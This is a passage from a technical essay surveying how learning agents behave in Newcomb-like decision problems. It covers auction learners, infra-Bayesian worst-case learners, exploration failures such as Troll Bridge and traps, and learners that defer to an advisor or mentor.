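The first step fails if the predictor doesn't know when the agent will run a test. Suppose the predictor knows only that the agent nearly always two-boxes, and leaves the opaque box empty every time. With just the first two hypotheses in the auction, "one-box and expect 10" wins round 3 as before, but it gets nothing and loses its bid. It saves up and wins again in rounds 11, 41, 155 and 587, with the same result.

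The record of the hypothesis that recommends one-boxing falls by 10 with each test, as coverage requires. The agent's average estimate and average reward both approach 5, so the agent satisfies both conditions while two-boxing in almost every round. Requiring infinitely many tests of one-boxing therefore doesn't rule out the two-boxing equilibrium if the predictor fails to anticipate the tests.

The auction involves no random draws once it has a fixed rule for ties, so the agent's probability of one-boxing in each round is either 0 or 1. A policy predictor that knows this probability therefore knows the action in advance, and fills the box in round 3. The agent goes on to one-box in a game where softmax and ε-greedy learners can't settle on one-boxing. Each of its tests is a single action, but it also changes the policy from p = 0 to p = 1 for that round, which the predictor can see.

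The predictor needs enough computing power to run the auction, which is slightly more than any one hypothesis needs. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the auction couldn't take less. If a hypothesis could compute the agent's choice, it could always recommend whichever option the agent doesn't choose and promise the maximum reward. The agent would keep rejecting the hypothesis without ever testing it.

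The agent also does badly against a track-record predictor, but for a different reason. The theory deliberately has the agent seek the highest reward in the present round only. One hypothesis it can test is "two-box, and expect 15 if the last k choices were one-boxing and 5 otherwise". If hypotheses can depend on past choices, following this one always yields the reward it predicts. By Theorem 3, the agent must then earn at least as much as two-boxing would pay in each round, given the choices already made. One-boxing pays 5 less, so the agent learns to two-box.

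The designer can avoid this by making each decision problem a block of rounds. If the blocks are long enough, one-boxing throughout a block pays more than two-boxing, regardless of what happened in earlier rounds, and the same theorem then implies one-boxing.

### Against regret and compulsory coin tosses

Oesterheld and colleagues argue against requiring low regret by describing a problem, the Simplified Adversarial Offer, in which no deterministic agent can achieve it. One option pays 1/2 for certain. The other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the sure option in this same problem, and 0 otherwise. Whichever option a deterministic agent takes, the other would have paid 1/2 more. Its external regret therefore grows by at least 1/4 per round on average, and by 1/2 if it always takes the same option. The agent that Oesterheld and colleagues propose learns to take the sure 1/2.

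An agent that can randomise independently of the offer can reduce its average regret to zero. They accept that artificial agents can almost always randomise this way in practice, since an adversary would need the program, the exact state of the machine and all of its random inputs to predict their choices. But they find it odd for a theory of rational learning to depend on independent randomisation. An agent could conceivably lack it, and a theory of choice should assume as little as possible about the problems an agent meets.

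Their other objection applies even when the agent can randomise. In a variant of Newcomb's problem, the first option pays 1/4 + p/2, where p is the probability that the agent takes it. The second pays p/4 more than the first.

| Probability p of the first option | Average reward | External regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

An agent that minimises regret would choose p = 0 and earn the least possible. If the second option paid as much as the first, every policy would have zero regret, although p = 1 would still earn the most.

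This is a good objection to external regret, but it doesn't apply to policy regret, because policy regret in the table is 0.75 minus the average reward and is zero at p = 1.

Not randomizing can also lower a learner's payoff. In Death in Damascus, a man whose choice Death can always foresee gets 0, while one who tosses a coin Death can't foresee averages 5. The theory doesn't require him to toss the coin, but if "toss a coin to decide where to go" is one of his options, the theorem for random payoffs applies and he learns to average at least 5.

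### Why two good learners can do badly together

When two of these agents play a game with each other, the theory barely constrains where they end up. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a "folk theorem", the game theory term for a result showing that a very wide range of outcomes can be stable. For any pattern of play that gives each player more than they could guarantee themselves with a fixed action, there are two agents that meet the standard and settle arbitrarily close to that pattern.

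In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 10, 0, 15 and 5, each player can guarantee 5 by defecting. The two agents may settle on cooperation and earn 10 each, which many other learning rules can't achieve, but they may also settle on a pattern that gives each of them 5.01. In the coordination game, a player can't guarantee anything above 0, because the other may always choose a different action. Two agents could then choose different actions in nine rounds out of ten, both choose b in the tenth, and average 0.1 when they could have averaged 2.

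The proof shows how an agent can keep testing and still learn so little. Each player holds its estimate at a fixed level, somewhat below the reward from the pattern. Occasionally, one player tries each of its actions while the other plays the most damaging reply, and only these rounds count as tests. Any hypothesis that promises more than the estimate does badly in these tests. Coverage requires infinitely many tests of such a hypothesis, but it doesn't require the rewards in those tests to be typical of what the action would earn in other rounds.

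### Judging a policy by its worst case

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed the second theory, infra-Bayesianism. An ordinary Bayesian learner assigns probabilities to complete descriptions of the environment, and the usual guarantees assume that one of these descriptions is true. That assumption is demanding when the environment contains a predictor that can run the learner's own program. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be incomplete, describing a set of admissible environments without specifying which of them is more likely. The learner chooses the policy with the highest average reward in the worst admissible environment for that policy.

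Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) introduces the rule with bets on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn. If you know only that between 20 and 60 of the 100 balls are red, a bet that pays 10 on red is worth 2 under the rule.

*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* applies this approach to repeated Newcomb problems with a perfect predictor. The hypothesis does not specify which policy the predictor expected. If the learner acts against that expectation, the model treats the case as a logical contradiction. Contradictions count as causing no loss, so they are never the worst case.

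| Policy | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | 10 | Contradiction | 10 |
| Always two-box | Contradiction | 5 | 5 |

A learner that considers this hypothesis must come to one-box if it is to have low regret. The hypothesis does a lot of the work here, since it already contains the fact that the predictor is never wrong. But the learner can also manage with much less. In her 2019 comments on *Formalising decision theory is hard*, Kosoy argues from incomplete hypotheses that each state a single fact about the environment. Against an action predictor, "one-boxing pays at least 10" and "two-boxing pays at least 5" are both true. A learner that does at least as well as every true guarantee has to earn 10. (The guarantee plays the same part as the promise in Theorem 3.)

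The same method deals with a predictor that is much slower than the learner. Such a predictor may get the forecast wrong if it tries to simulate the learner and the learner runs programs that take too much computation to copy. Kosoy suggests that the learner can discover the hypothesis that the box will be full if it one-boxes and runs no such programs. This hypothesis guarantees a payoff of 10. A more detailed hypothesis might give the exact forecast for every internal state of the learner, but it guarantees only 5 because it leaves open which state the learner will be in. So the learner comes to keep its computations simple enough for the predictor to simulate.

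### XOR blackmail

In XOR blackmail, a letter demanding 10 arrives if either a disaster costing 1,000 will happen or the agent would pay, but not both. Refusing to pay is the better policy, although paying looks better in the rounds with a letter.

The auction agent is vulnerable to this if its decision problems are the rounds in which a letter arrives. The hypothesis "pay and expect −10" is correct in every test, so by the argument of Theorem 3 the agent learns to pay. To learn to refuse, it would have to choose its policy before it knew whether a letter was coming.

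Kosoy's learner reaches the right answer by comparing what two incomplete hypotheses guarantee:

| Hypothesis | Policy it favours | Guaranteed average |
|---|---|---|
| The disaster has a 1% chance, whatever the agent does | Refuse | −10 |
| If the agent pays after a letter, there is no disaster | Pay | −1,000 |

The second hypothesis fits everything the agent will ever observe, but it doesn't specify how often letters come. In its worst case, no letters arrive and the disaster happens every time. It guarantees so little that it doesn't affect the agent's eventual behavior. A learner that can learn the first hypothesis must average at least −10, which it can do only by refusing nearly always.

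*Formalizing Newcombian problems* reaches the same result with a fuller model of the blackmailer. In this model, there is a 1% chance of termites, which do $1 million of damage, and the blackmailer demands $1,000. Refusing costs an average of $10,000 per round, and paying costs $10,990.

### A full box that the learner never sees

The worst-case rule fails in a version of the problem with two transparent boxes. The predictor fills the second box only if it expects the agent to take just that box on seeing it full. An agent that would do so earns 10 in every round if the predictor forecasts its choice correctly. But the agent's hypothesis also allows the predictor to expect it to take both. The second box is then empty, and the agent never faces a full one, so nothing contradicts the wrong forecast. No policy guarantees more than 5, and the learner gets 5 by taking both boxes whenever it finds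 the second one empty.

This version violates a condition that *Formalizing Newcombian problems* calls "pseudocausality". Roughly, the condition requires that a worse policy differ from the best one in some situation that can arise under the worse policy. If it holds, a learner that does best by its worst-case model also does best in the real problem, provided it gives enough weight to the future.

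Counterfactual mugging meets the condition. A predictor tosses a coin and asks the agent for $100 on heads. On tails, it gives the agent $10,000 if it predicts the agent would have paid on heads. Kosoy said in 2019 that learning with incomplete models doesn't work in this problem, because the agent can't learn how a prediction about heads affects what happens on tails. In the later model, an agent that pays disproves a forecast that it won't pay each time the coin lands heads, and paying is the best policy.

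With enough rounds, a little noise makes taking only the full box the best policy in the transparent version too. Suppose the predictor mistakenly fills the box in 1% of the rounds in which it expects the agent to take both. Each mistake puts the agent in a situation that its own exploration could not have reached, and an agent that takes only the full box then contradicts the forecast. The chance of no such mistake in 500 of these rounds is 0.7%, so the wrong forecast soon stops mattering as a worst case.

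### How quickly can it learn?

Arguments like Kosoy's show where a successful learner must end up, given that such a learner exists. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, work out when one does. They measure regret against the best worst-case average reward that the true hypothesis allows. In the box game with an action predictor, this benchmark is 10, so a habitual two-boxer has a regret of 5 per round.

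The algorithm keeps a running estimate of what each action leads to. It chooses action probabilities so that it either earns nearly as much as the remaining hypotheses guarantee or gets evidence that distinguishes those hypotheses from its estimate. It discards a hypothesis once the accumulated mismatch is too large.

The estimates come from a simulated prediction market, which resembles the auction. Each hypothesis has a bettor that profits if the hypothesis is true and the estimates contradict it. A pessimistic bettor profits if the estimates are too high. The program sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens, so none of them can profit forever. The pessimist is necessary because an estimate can be consistent with a true hypothesis and still be too high. For example, if the hypothesis is that an action yields at least 0.7 and it actually yields 0.8,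 an estimate of 0.9 is consistent with the hypothesis but 0.1 too high.

Appel and Kosoy show that total regret need grow only about as fast as the square root of the number of rounds for two classes of problems. In one class, each hypothesis restricts the probabilities of the outcomes by linear equations. In the other, each round is a task with a fixed number of steps, states and actions. They don't claim that their algorithm is practical to run.

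The difficulty returns if the learner draws its action at random and faces a policy predictor, which knows only the odds. "One-boxing pays at least 10" is then false. Taken as single actions, one-boxing is guaranteed to pay only at least 0 and two-boxing at least 5, so the best guarantee is 5. In her 2019 comments, Kosoy thought that an incomplete hypothesis could describe such a predictor, but that the hypothesis would have to be fairly complicated.

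The task is much easier if the learner treats p as its action and the predictor sees each p it picks. The average reward is then 5 + 5p, which is linear in p. This puts the game in a class for which Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, give a polynomial-time algorithm. In this class, the actions form a ball (here the interval from 0 to 1), and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations relating the action to the average outcome. The algorithm's regret also grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds, which is the best possible rate. Kosoy and Pathak prove that several small extensions of the class are NP-hard, so an efficient learner for them almost certainly doesn't exist.

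A simpler algorithm in the same paper holds each action for a whole block, like the learners in the two previous sections. In a run of a million rounds, a block lasts 10,000. The algorithm keeps a list of the average outcomes it treats as possible, which starts out nearly empty, and assumes that nothing worse than the listed outcomes can happen. It first tries actions with no listed outcome, and then the action whose worst listed outcome is best. If a block's average isn't on the list, the algorithm adds it. The learner therefore explores because it is optimistic about what it hasn't yet seen, without needing random draws. Its regret grows as the number of rounds to the power 2/3.

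### What the 2026 implementation tested

The program by Aryal and colleagues is the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner. It divides the range of p into candidate policies, calculates the worst-case value of each, draws an action from the policy with the highest worst-case value, and passes both the policy and the action to the environment. The program switched to one-boxing at a predictor accuracy of 0.55, where every policy earns an average of 5.5 with its boxes of 10 and 1. At an accuracy of 0.9, always one-boxing earns an average of 9 and always two-boxing earns 2.

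Because the program knew the payoffs and the accuracy from the start, the experiment tests policy choice, not exploration. It also hardly tests the worst-case rule. When a learner knows which environment it is in, a policy's worst-case reward is its expected reward, so any program that compared policies by expected reward would have made the same choices.

Another of their experiments did involve learning. One arm gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.3 and the other with probability 0.7, and the learner didn't know which was which. In "risky" worlds, the arm with the higher probability also carried a small chance of losing 1,000, so each pull yielded 9.6 less on average than a pull of the other arm. The infra-Bayesian learner assigned no probability to being in a risky world, while the Bayesian learners it was compared with did.

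| Worlds | Learner | Median regret |
|---|---|---|
| 99% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Greedy Bayesian that expects 99% | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Greedy Bayesian that expects 1% | 609.6 |
| 1% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 |
| 1% risky | Greedy Bayesian that expects 1% | 0.4 |

The worst-case rule protected the learner where a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior kept pulling the trapped arm, but it did no better than a Bayesian with the right prior. In the mostly safe worlds, its median regret of 39.6 equals the regret from taking the worse arm 99 times. It could have gathered evidence that there was no trap only by pulling the better arm.

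## Exploration that never takes place or is punished

Most of the guarantees so far require a learner to keep trying every option. In some environments it can't, and in others doing so misleads or ruins it.

### A trial that never comes up

Parfit's Hitchhiker is closely related to Newcomb's problem. A driver finds someone stranded in the desert and will take them to town only if they will pay on arrival. Once in town, the hitchhiker gains nothing by paying. But the driver can predict who won't pay, and leaves them behind.

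In the original story, the hitchhiker then dies. The problem can only be repeated if the hitchhiker survives, so suppose instead that staying in the desert gives a reward of −100, that paying the driver gives a reward of −10, and that the driver always predicts correctly.

| Learner's plan for town | Driver's response | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Gives the lift | −10 |
| Don't pay | Drives off | −100 |

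Reaching town and not paying would cost nothing, but with this driver it never happens.

Suppose a learner normally pays but is set to explore by not paying the next time it is in town. The driver foresees this and drives off. Because the learner hasn't been to town, the plan carries over to the next round, and the driver drives off again. This is called stuck exploration. After 1,000 rounds, the learner has lost 90,000 compared with paying every time, and it still hasn't tried not paying.

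The simplest fix is to tie the trial to the time instead of the place. A pseudo-random function of the round number could select 1% of rounds, and the learner wouldn't pay in those. The driver leaves the learner behind in the selected rounds, but the next round is usually an ordinary one, in which the learner pays. With this fix, the learner loses only 0.9 per round on average.

The fix ends the loop, but the learner still never sees what happens when it doesn't pay in town. In its records, it visited town thousands of times and paid every time. An agent that uses evidential decision theory could infer from this odd pattern that someone is predicting it. AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment but treats itself as separate from all of them, can't infer this directly. It would notice something strange and might settle on a spurious explanation.

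A learner that keeps one estimate for each action in town can do much worse. Its estimate for not paying stays at the starting value because no reward ever updates it. If that value is 0, not paying looks better than paying, which costs 10, so the learner plans not to pay and the driver leaves it behind in almost every round. High starting estimates saved the greedy learner from the two-boxing equilibrium because it could act on them and correct them. Here the high estimate for not paying is never corrected, so the learner stays in the desert.

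The premise that fails is that the learner keeps trying every option. It schedules trials forever, but the driver's forecast prevents every one of them. (A driver who knew only the learner's odds would sometimes let a trial happen. The learner would then find that not paying saves 10, and learn to stay in the desert that way.)

Critics of the example blame the learner, comparing it to someone who expects to win $1,000 if a coin lands heads and $1 if it lands tails, when the coin always lands tails. After a few losses, any sensible player changes their bet. The comparison isn't exact, since the coin lands tails whatever the player bets, while the driver responds to the learner's plan. But the critics are right that the learner gets evidence in every round, because it loses 100 each time. It only has to attribute that loss to the plan "don't pay", even though it never got to carry the plan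 out.

One critic's remedy does this by having the learner draw a plan at random before each round and commit to it, so that the driver can respond. The learner then adjusts the probability of each plan according to the result, but never lets it reach zero. This policy-level exploration solves the problem with a small loss. If the probability of not paying never falls below 1%, the learner keeps losing 0.9 per round.

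### An empty box for anyone who randomises

Nozick's rule against random choice, which Bell and colleagues left out of their version, changes which kinds of exploration work. Suppose the box is empty whenever the learner's action isn't certain in advance. The policy value is then 10 at p = 1 and 5(1 − p) at every lower p. A learner that one-boxes with probability 0.99 earns an average of 0.05 per round, because its 1% chance of two-boxing means the box is always empty.

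An ε-greedy learner therefore never finds a full box, even in the rounds when it doesn't explore. Letting the exploration rate fall as 1/t doesn't help, since the rate is still above zero in every round. Earlier guarantees relied on the loss from exploration shrinking along with the share of exploratory rounds, but here the learner loses the 10 in every round where it might explore, whether or not it does.

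A learner can avoid the penalty by deciding in advance when to try each action. Suppose it two-boxes for the first block of 100 rounds and one-boxes for the second. From then on it takes whichever action has the higher average reward, except in blocks whose number is a power of two, where it takes the other one. In a million rounds it two-boxes in 13 blocks and loses 500 in each.

| Learner | Share of boxes that are full | Average reward over a million rounds |
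|---|---|---|
| Explores at a fixed rate of 0.1 | 0% | about 4.5 |
| Explores at a rate of 1/t | practically 0% | about 5 |
| Runs trial blocks on a fixed schedule | 99.9% | 9.99 |

The schedule should include p = 1 itself. Between 0 and 1, the policy value falls by 0.5 for every increase of 0.1 in p, so even a learner that follows the true slope ends up always two-boxing. The continuity assumption fails here. Bell and colleagues use it in their convergence results, and it also justified searching a coarse list of policies.

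The ε-greedy learner satisfies all four premises of Oesterheld's law-of-effect argument. It keeps trying both actions, and their rewards are constant at 0 for one-boxing and 5 for two-boxing. It correctly learns that two-boxing is the better action for a learner that always randomises, but it can't learn from its own rewards that it would earn 10 by one-boxing if it stopped randomising. Oesterheld discussed random choice a month after publishing that argument, in *The law of effect, randomization and Newcomb's problem* (2018).

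### When is it rational to randomise?

A learner that is punished in this way for randomising needs a good reason to do it. *Why Be Random?* (Icard, 2019) begins with the standard Bayesian argument that there never is one. The expected reward of a coin toss between two options is a weighted average of their expected rewards, so it can't exceed the higher of the two. The argument also applies to exploration, because an agent with a prior over its possible environments can work out which sequence of trials has the highest expected total reward and carry it out without randomising.

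The argument assumes that an action yields the same reward whether the agent chose it directly or by a random device. Icard sets aside cases that violate this assumption, because they make the question of whether to randomise trivial. If an opponent in rock-paper-scissors learns the probabilities of your moves before choosing, you should obviously randomise. Nozick's rule also violates the assumption, but it penalises randomising, so you obviously shouldn't randomise under it.

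Icard finds two good reasons to randomise in the cases that remain. First, an agent may have no time to think further when the best option it has found so far involves randomising. Second, its memory may be limited. Suppose a driver will pass 35 stop signs, each with a 10% chance of a patrol officer who would impose a fine of 20 for not stopping. Stopping K times costs 1.1 to the power K in wear on the car.

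| Strategy | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Stop at 32 signs and skip 3 | 27.1 |
| Skip each sign with probability 0.1 | 27.4 |
| Always stop | 28.1 |
| Always skip | 70 |

The best strategy requires the driver to remember how many signs they have skipped. A driver with no memory does best by randomising.

The same reasoning explains much of the appeal of ε-greedy exploration, which lets a learner experiment in a tenth of rounds without tracking when it last did so. A fixed schedule needs a counter, but counting to a million takes only 20 bits. Against Nozick's predictor, having that counter raises the learner's reward by about 5 per round. Limited memory is therefore a weak reason to prefer ε-greedy exploration to a fixed schedule when the learner already stores a value estimate for each action.

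A milder predictor might punish exploration by emptying the box only in the rounds when the learner explores. A learner that prefers two-boxing then gets 5 for its usual choice and 0 for each exploratory one-boxing, so it keeps two-boxing. One that prefers one-boxing gets 10 for its usual choice and 5 for each exploratory two-boxing, so it keeps one-boxing. However much the learner explores, the habit it ends up with depends on its starting estimates.

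### A troll that punishes trials

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes the general difficulty. An agent with an exploration rule can take an action either because it looks best or because the rule picked it. The consequences may differ, for instance because others can predict the agent's deliberate choices but not its random exploration. An agent playing the Prisoner's Dilemma against a program that tries to imitate it might start out cooperating. When the agent defects at random, the program doesn't predict it and still cooperates. Defecting therefore looks profitable, and the agent learns to defect on purpose. The program then learns to predict this and defects as well.

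Abram Demski's essay *Troll Bridge*, which credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, turns this difficulty into a decision problem. An agent wants to cross a bridge guarded by a troll, who blows up the bridge if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason". The agent gets 10 for crossing safely, 0 for staying put and −10 if the bridge blows up. For a learner, crossing as an experiment counts as a dumb reason.

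If an ε-greedy learner with an exploration rate of 0.1 starts with estimates of 0 for staying put and −1 for crossing, it crosses only to explore. The bridge blows up every time, which confirms its low estimate, and the learner averages −1 per round. If the estimate for crossing starts at +1 instead, the learner crosses on purpose in the first round, gets 10, and goes on crossing. It then stays put only to explore, and it averages 9 per round.

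The law-of-effect argument fails here because the reward depends on why the learner acts as well as on what it does. The predictors in the earlier sections responded to what the learner did, or was likely to do, so a learner could show them its whole policy and see the result. That may not work with the troll. If the troll regards a block of deliberate crossings as an experiment, it blows up the bridge in every one of those rounds.

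Other ways of exploring are vulnerable too, and *Musings on Exploration* describes a troll for each of several standard methods. Some learners add a bonus to the estimates of actions they have rarely tried, and the troll can attack whenever they cross because of the bonus. Others estimate the value of the information a trial would bring, and the troll can attack whenever that value is high. The essay at first exempts Thompson sampling, which has no separate exploration rule. After a commenter objected that it still randomises over what to believe, the author found a troll for it as well, which attacks whenever crossing isn't the option the learner ranks highest.

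*Musings on Exploration* concludes that the test is unfair because it takes away randomised experiments, the main way to find out what causes what. This seems right for learners that rely on rewards alone. A learner that crosses only to experiment can't tell this bridge from one that blows up under everybody, because both give it the same data. A high starting estimate for crossing is still a worthwhile precaution, since it leads to only a few explosions if the bridge is always unsafe and gains 10 per round if only experiments are punished.

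Demski also thinks that a troll for reward learners misses the point of the problem. He considers a harsher troll that also attacks anyone who crosses without a record of successful crossings, so nobody ever crosses safely. But a learner that stops crossing after being blown up every time is reacting sensibly.

### A proof that stops the agent from crossing

The original problem is about agents that reason logically, and a favourable starting belief doesn't help them. In the simplest version, the agent tries to prove what payoff each action would bring, then takes the action with the highest proven payoff. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and the agent's logic is inconsistent, meaning it can prove a contradiction.

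The agent can then use Löb's theorem to prove "if I cross, I get −10". By this theorem, a system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for some statement S can also prove S itself.

1. Suppose the statement is provable, and suppose that the agent crosses anyway.
2. The agent crosses only if it has proved that crossing brings a better payoff, such as 10.
3. It has then proved two different payoffs for the action it takes, so its logic is inconsistent.
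4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent does get −10.
5. So if the statement is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove it, and it stays put.

This may be excusable in an agent that relies on proofs, since it can't prove that its own logic is consistent. But the argument also works for agents that weigh probabilities, however small the damage. If the agent lost only 0.000001 in the explosion, it would still give up a likely gain of 10, because it is certain of whatever it has proved.

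Random exploration doesn't help either if the troll punishes random crossings. If the agent had proved that crossing yields −10, it would cross only by exploring or through a fault in its logic. The bridge would blow up in both cases, so the same proof still works. Demski reports that a learning agent built on a logical inductor may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, until it finds the proof and stops.

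One commenter found the agent's reasoning quite sane, and Demski answered with an example from chess. A player considering an unusual move should work out what would follow from it on the board. If they instead assume that only a mad player would make it, and that the rest of the game would therefore go badly, they may reject a good move just because they don't usually make it.

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski looks for an agent whose estimate of what crossing would cause is separate from what it can infer from assuming that it crosses. The two should agree in situations that actually arise, but a proof about a hypothetical crossing shouldn't determine the causal estimate. The agent would then still cross in step 1 because crossing looks good, without needing a second proof, and the argument would fail. Demski says he hasn't yet constructed such an agent.

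### Traps

An unlucky trial can also do permanent damage. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, calls a state a trap if entering it makes the learner's regret grow in proportion to the length of the game, whatever the learner does afterwards. In her example, one action gives a reward of 1 in every round, the other leads to a state where the reward is always 0, and the learner doesn't know which action is which.

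No learning method can reliably avoid the trap, because the learner has no information until it acts and can't undo the action. As with the opponent that bases every later loss on the learner's first action, the expected loss over T rounds is at least T/2 in one of the two possible worlds.

The earlier advice was to reduce exploration slowly so that the learner doesn't give up on one-boxing too soon, but a trap can reverse this advice. Suppose the predictor fills the box until the learner first two-boxes, then leaves it empty forever. A learner that one-boxes by habit and explores at a rate of 1/t from round 2 is certain to lose the full boxes eventually, but at a rate of 1/t² it has an even chance of keeping them forever.

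Most guarantees avoid the problem by assumption. Some assume that the learner can get from any state to any other, so it can recover from every mistake. Others divide the game into episodes. Either everything resets after each episode, or regret in each episode is measured given what happened in earlier ones, so a learner already in a trap can still have low regret. Kosoy notes that algorithms with low regret of this last kind over a wide enough class of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

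Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a similar result for very general learners. They call a learner asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, its expected future reward approaches the best it could get from its current position. Even a learner in a trap counts as optimal if it does as well as the trap allows. Asymptotically optimal learners still have to take extreme risks. If a learner stopped trying some sequence of actions, it would not be optimal in an environment where the next attempt led to near-perfect rewards forever. So unless the true environment offers such rewards, the learner must keep trying every sequence of actions.

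It follows that, with probability 1, any event either happens or eventually becomes impossible for the learner to bring about. Cohen and colleagues apply this to the agent's own destruction. If each attempt at something carries a 1% risk of destruction, the learner has a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts and a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000. It can escape destruction only by losing the ability to destroy itself, which for a capable agent in the real world would mean losing many other abilities too.

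### Ruling out traps, or avoiding them

A designer can give the learner a prior that rules traps out. The learner then explores freely, with the usual guarantees if the prior is correct and no protection from traps if it is wrong. Demski points out in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* that an agent forced to explore would eventually press a button that destroys the world. He prefers an agent that experiments only when it expects the information to be worth the risk, and hopes to show that only a belief in traps can stop such an agent from learning.

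Leike and colleagues explain that an agent maximising expected reward under its prior avoids actions it considers dangerous, so it may never collect the evidence that would correct the prior. Under the "dogmatic" prior they describe, any departure from a given policy is very likely to lead to zero reward forever, so the agent sticks to that policy unless it already expects very little reward from it.

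A dogmatic prior can produce the two-boxing equilibrium even in a learner that plans perfectly. Suppose a learner knows that two-boxing always yields a reward of 5. It believes that one-boxing yields 10 forever with probability x, and otherwise leads to a trap that yields 0 forever. One-boxing is then worth trying only if 10x > 5, so x must be above 1/2. This threshold is the same however patient the learner is, because a failed trial also loses the reward from every later round. Without the trap, a patient learner would try one-boxing at a much lower x, because a failed trial would lose only one round's reward.

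*Musings on Exploration* argues that excessive caution shouldn't be a lasting problem, because one can learn about most dangers from safer evidence. For example, small tests and models are enough to learn what firing a full nuclear arsenal would do. Kosoy replied in the comments that such evidence may not exist. If the only way to escape the death of the universe were an experiment that might destroy the universe, there might be no safe way to find out whether to try it.

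Kosoy also argued that whether a choice contains a trap depends on how uncertainty is described. Suppose one action leads to heaven with probability 70% and to hell otherwise, while another gives even odds of each. An agent that treats these as plain chances takes the first action and has nothing to regret. If the agent assumes that hidden facts already determine the outcome, the same choice contains a trap, because in some possible worlds the first action leads to hell. Kosoy concluded that designers can realistically aim for an agent that does as well as possible according to the designers' own beliefs, but not for one that survives every trap.

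### Asking for advice

Kosoy's delegative learner gets the missing information from an advisor. In any round, the learner can act for itself or let the advisor choose, and it sees what the advisor did. The advisor must never take an action that destroys long-term value, and in every state it must have at least some small probability of taking an action that is best in the long run.

The learner starts with a list of hypotheses about the environment and the advisor, and uses a form of Thompson sampling to choose which one to act on. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action is safe and the learner takes it. Otherwise, it delegates to the advisor. In the example with two actions, the learner delegates once, sees which action the advisor takes, and from then on knows which one is safe.

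The learner needs advice less often as its planning horizon grows. If the horizon grows 10,000-fold, the number of delegations grows only about tenfold, and the bound on its regret per round falls to about a tenth. The advisor doesn't have to be good at the task. In an ordinary bandit problem, where no action is fatal, even an advisor that chooses at random meets both conditions. But the guarantee is also limited to finite lists of hypotheses, states and actions, and the designer must set the algorithm's parameters for a particular horizon.

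Cohen and colleagues propose a learner called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. It is more likely to hand over control when the expected information gain from a stretch of exploration is higher. In the long run, it is guaranteed to perform at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers falls to zero. Mentee can handle a much wider range of environments than Kosoy's learner, but its guarantee is weaker. In a simulation with a weak mentor and mistakes that couldn't be undone, it did better than both the mentor and existing asymptotically optimal agents.

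In the box game with a perfect action predictor, a mentor that always two-boxes would therefore guarantee Mentee only 5 per round. Kosoy's learner could do better with an advisor that usually two-boxes, as long as the advisor sometimes one-boxes and the predictor also foresees the advisor's choices. Neither guarantee covers a policy predictor, because both assume that the environment responds only to actions, not to the probabilities with which they are chosen.
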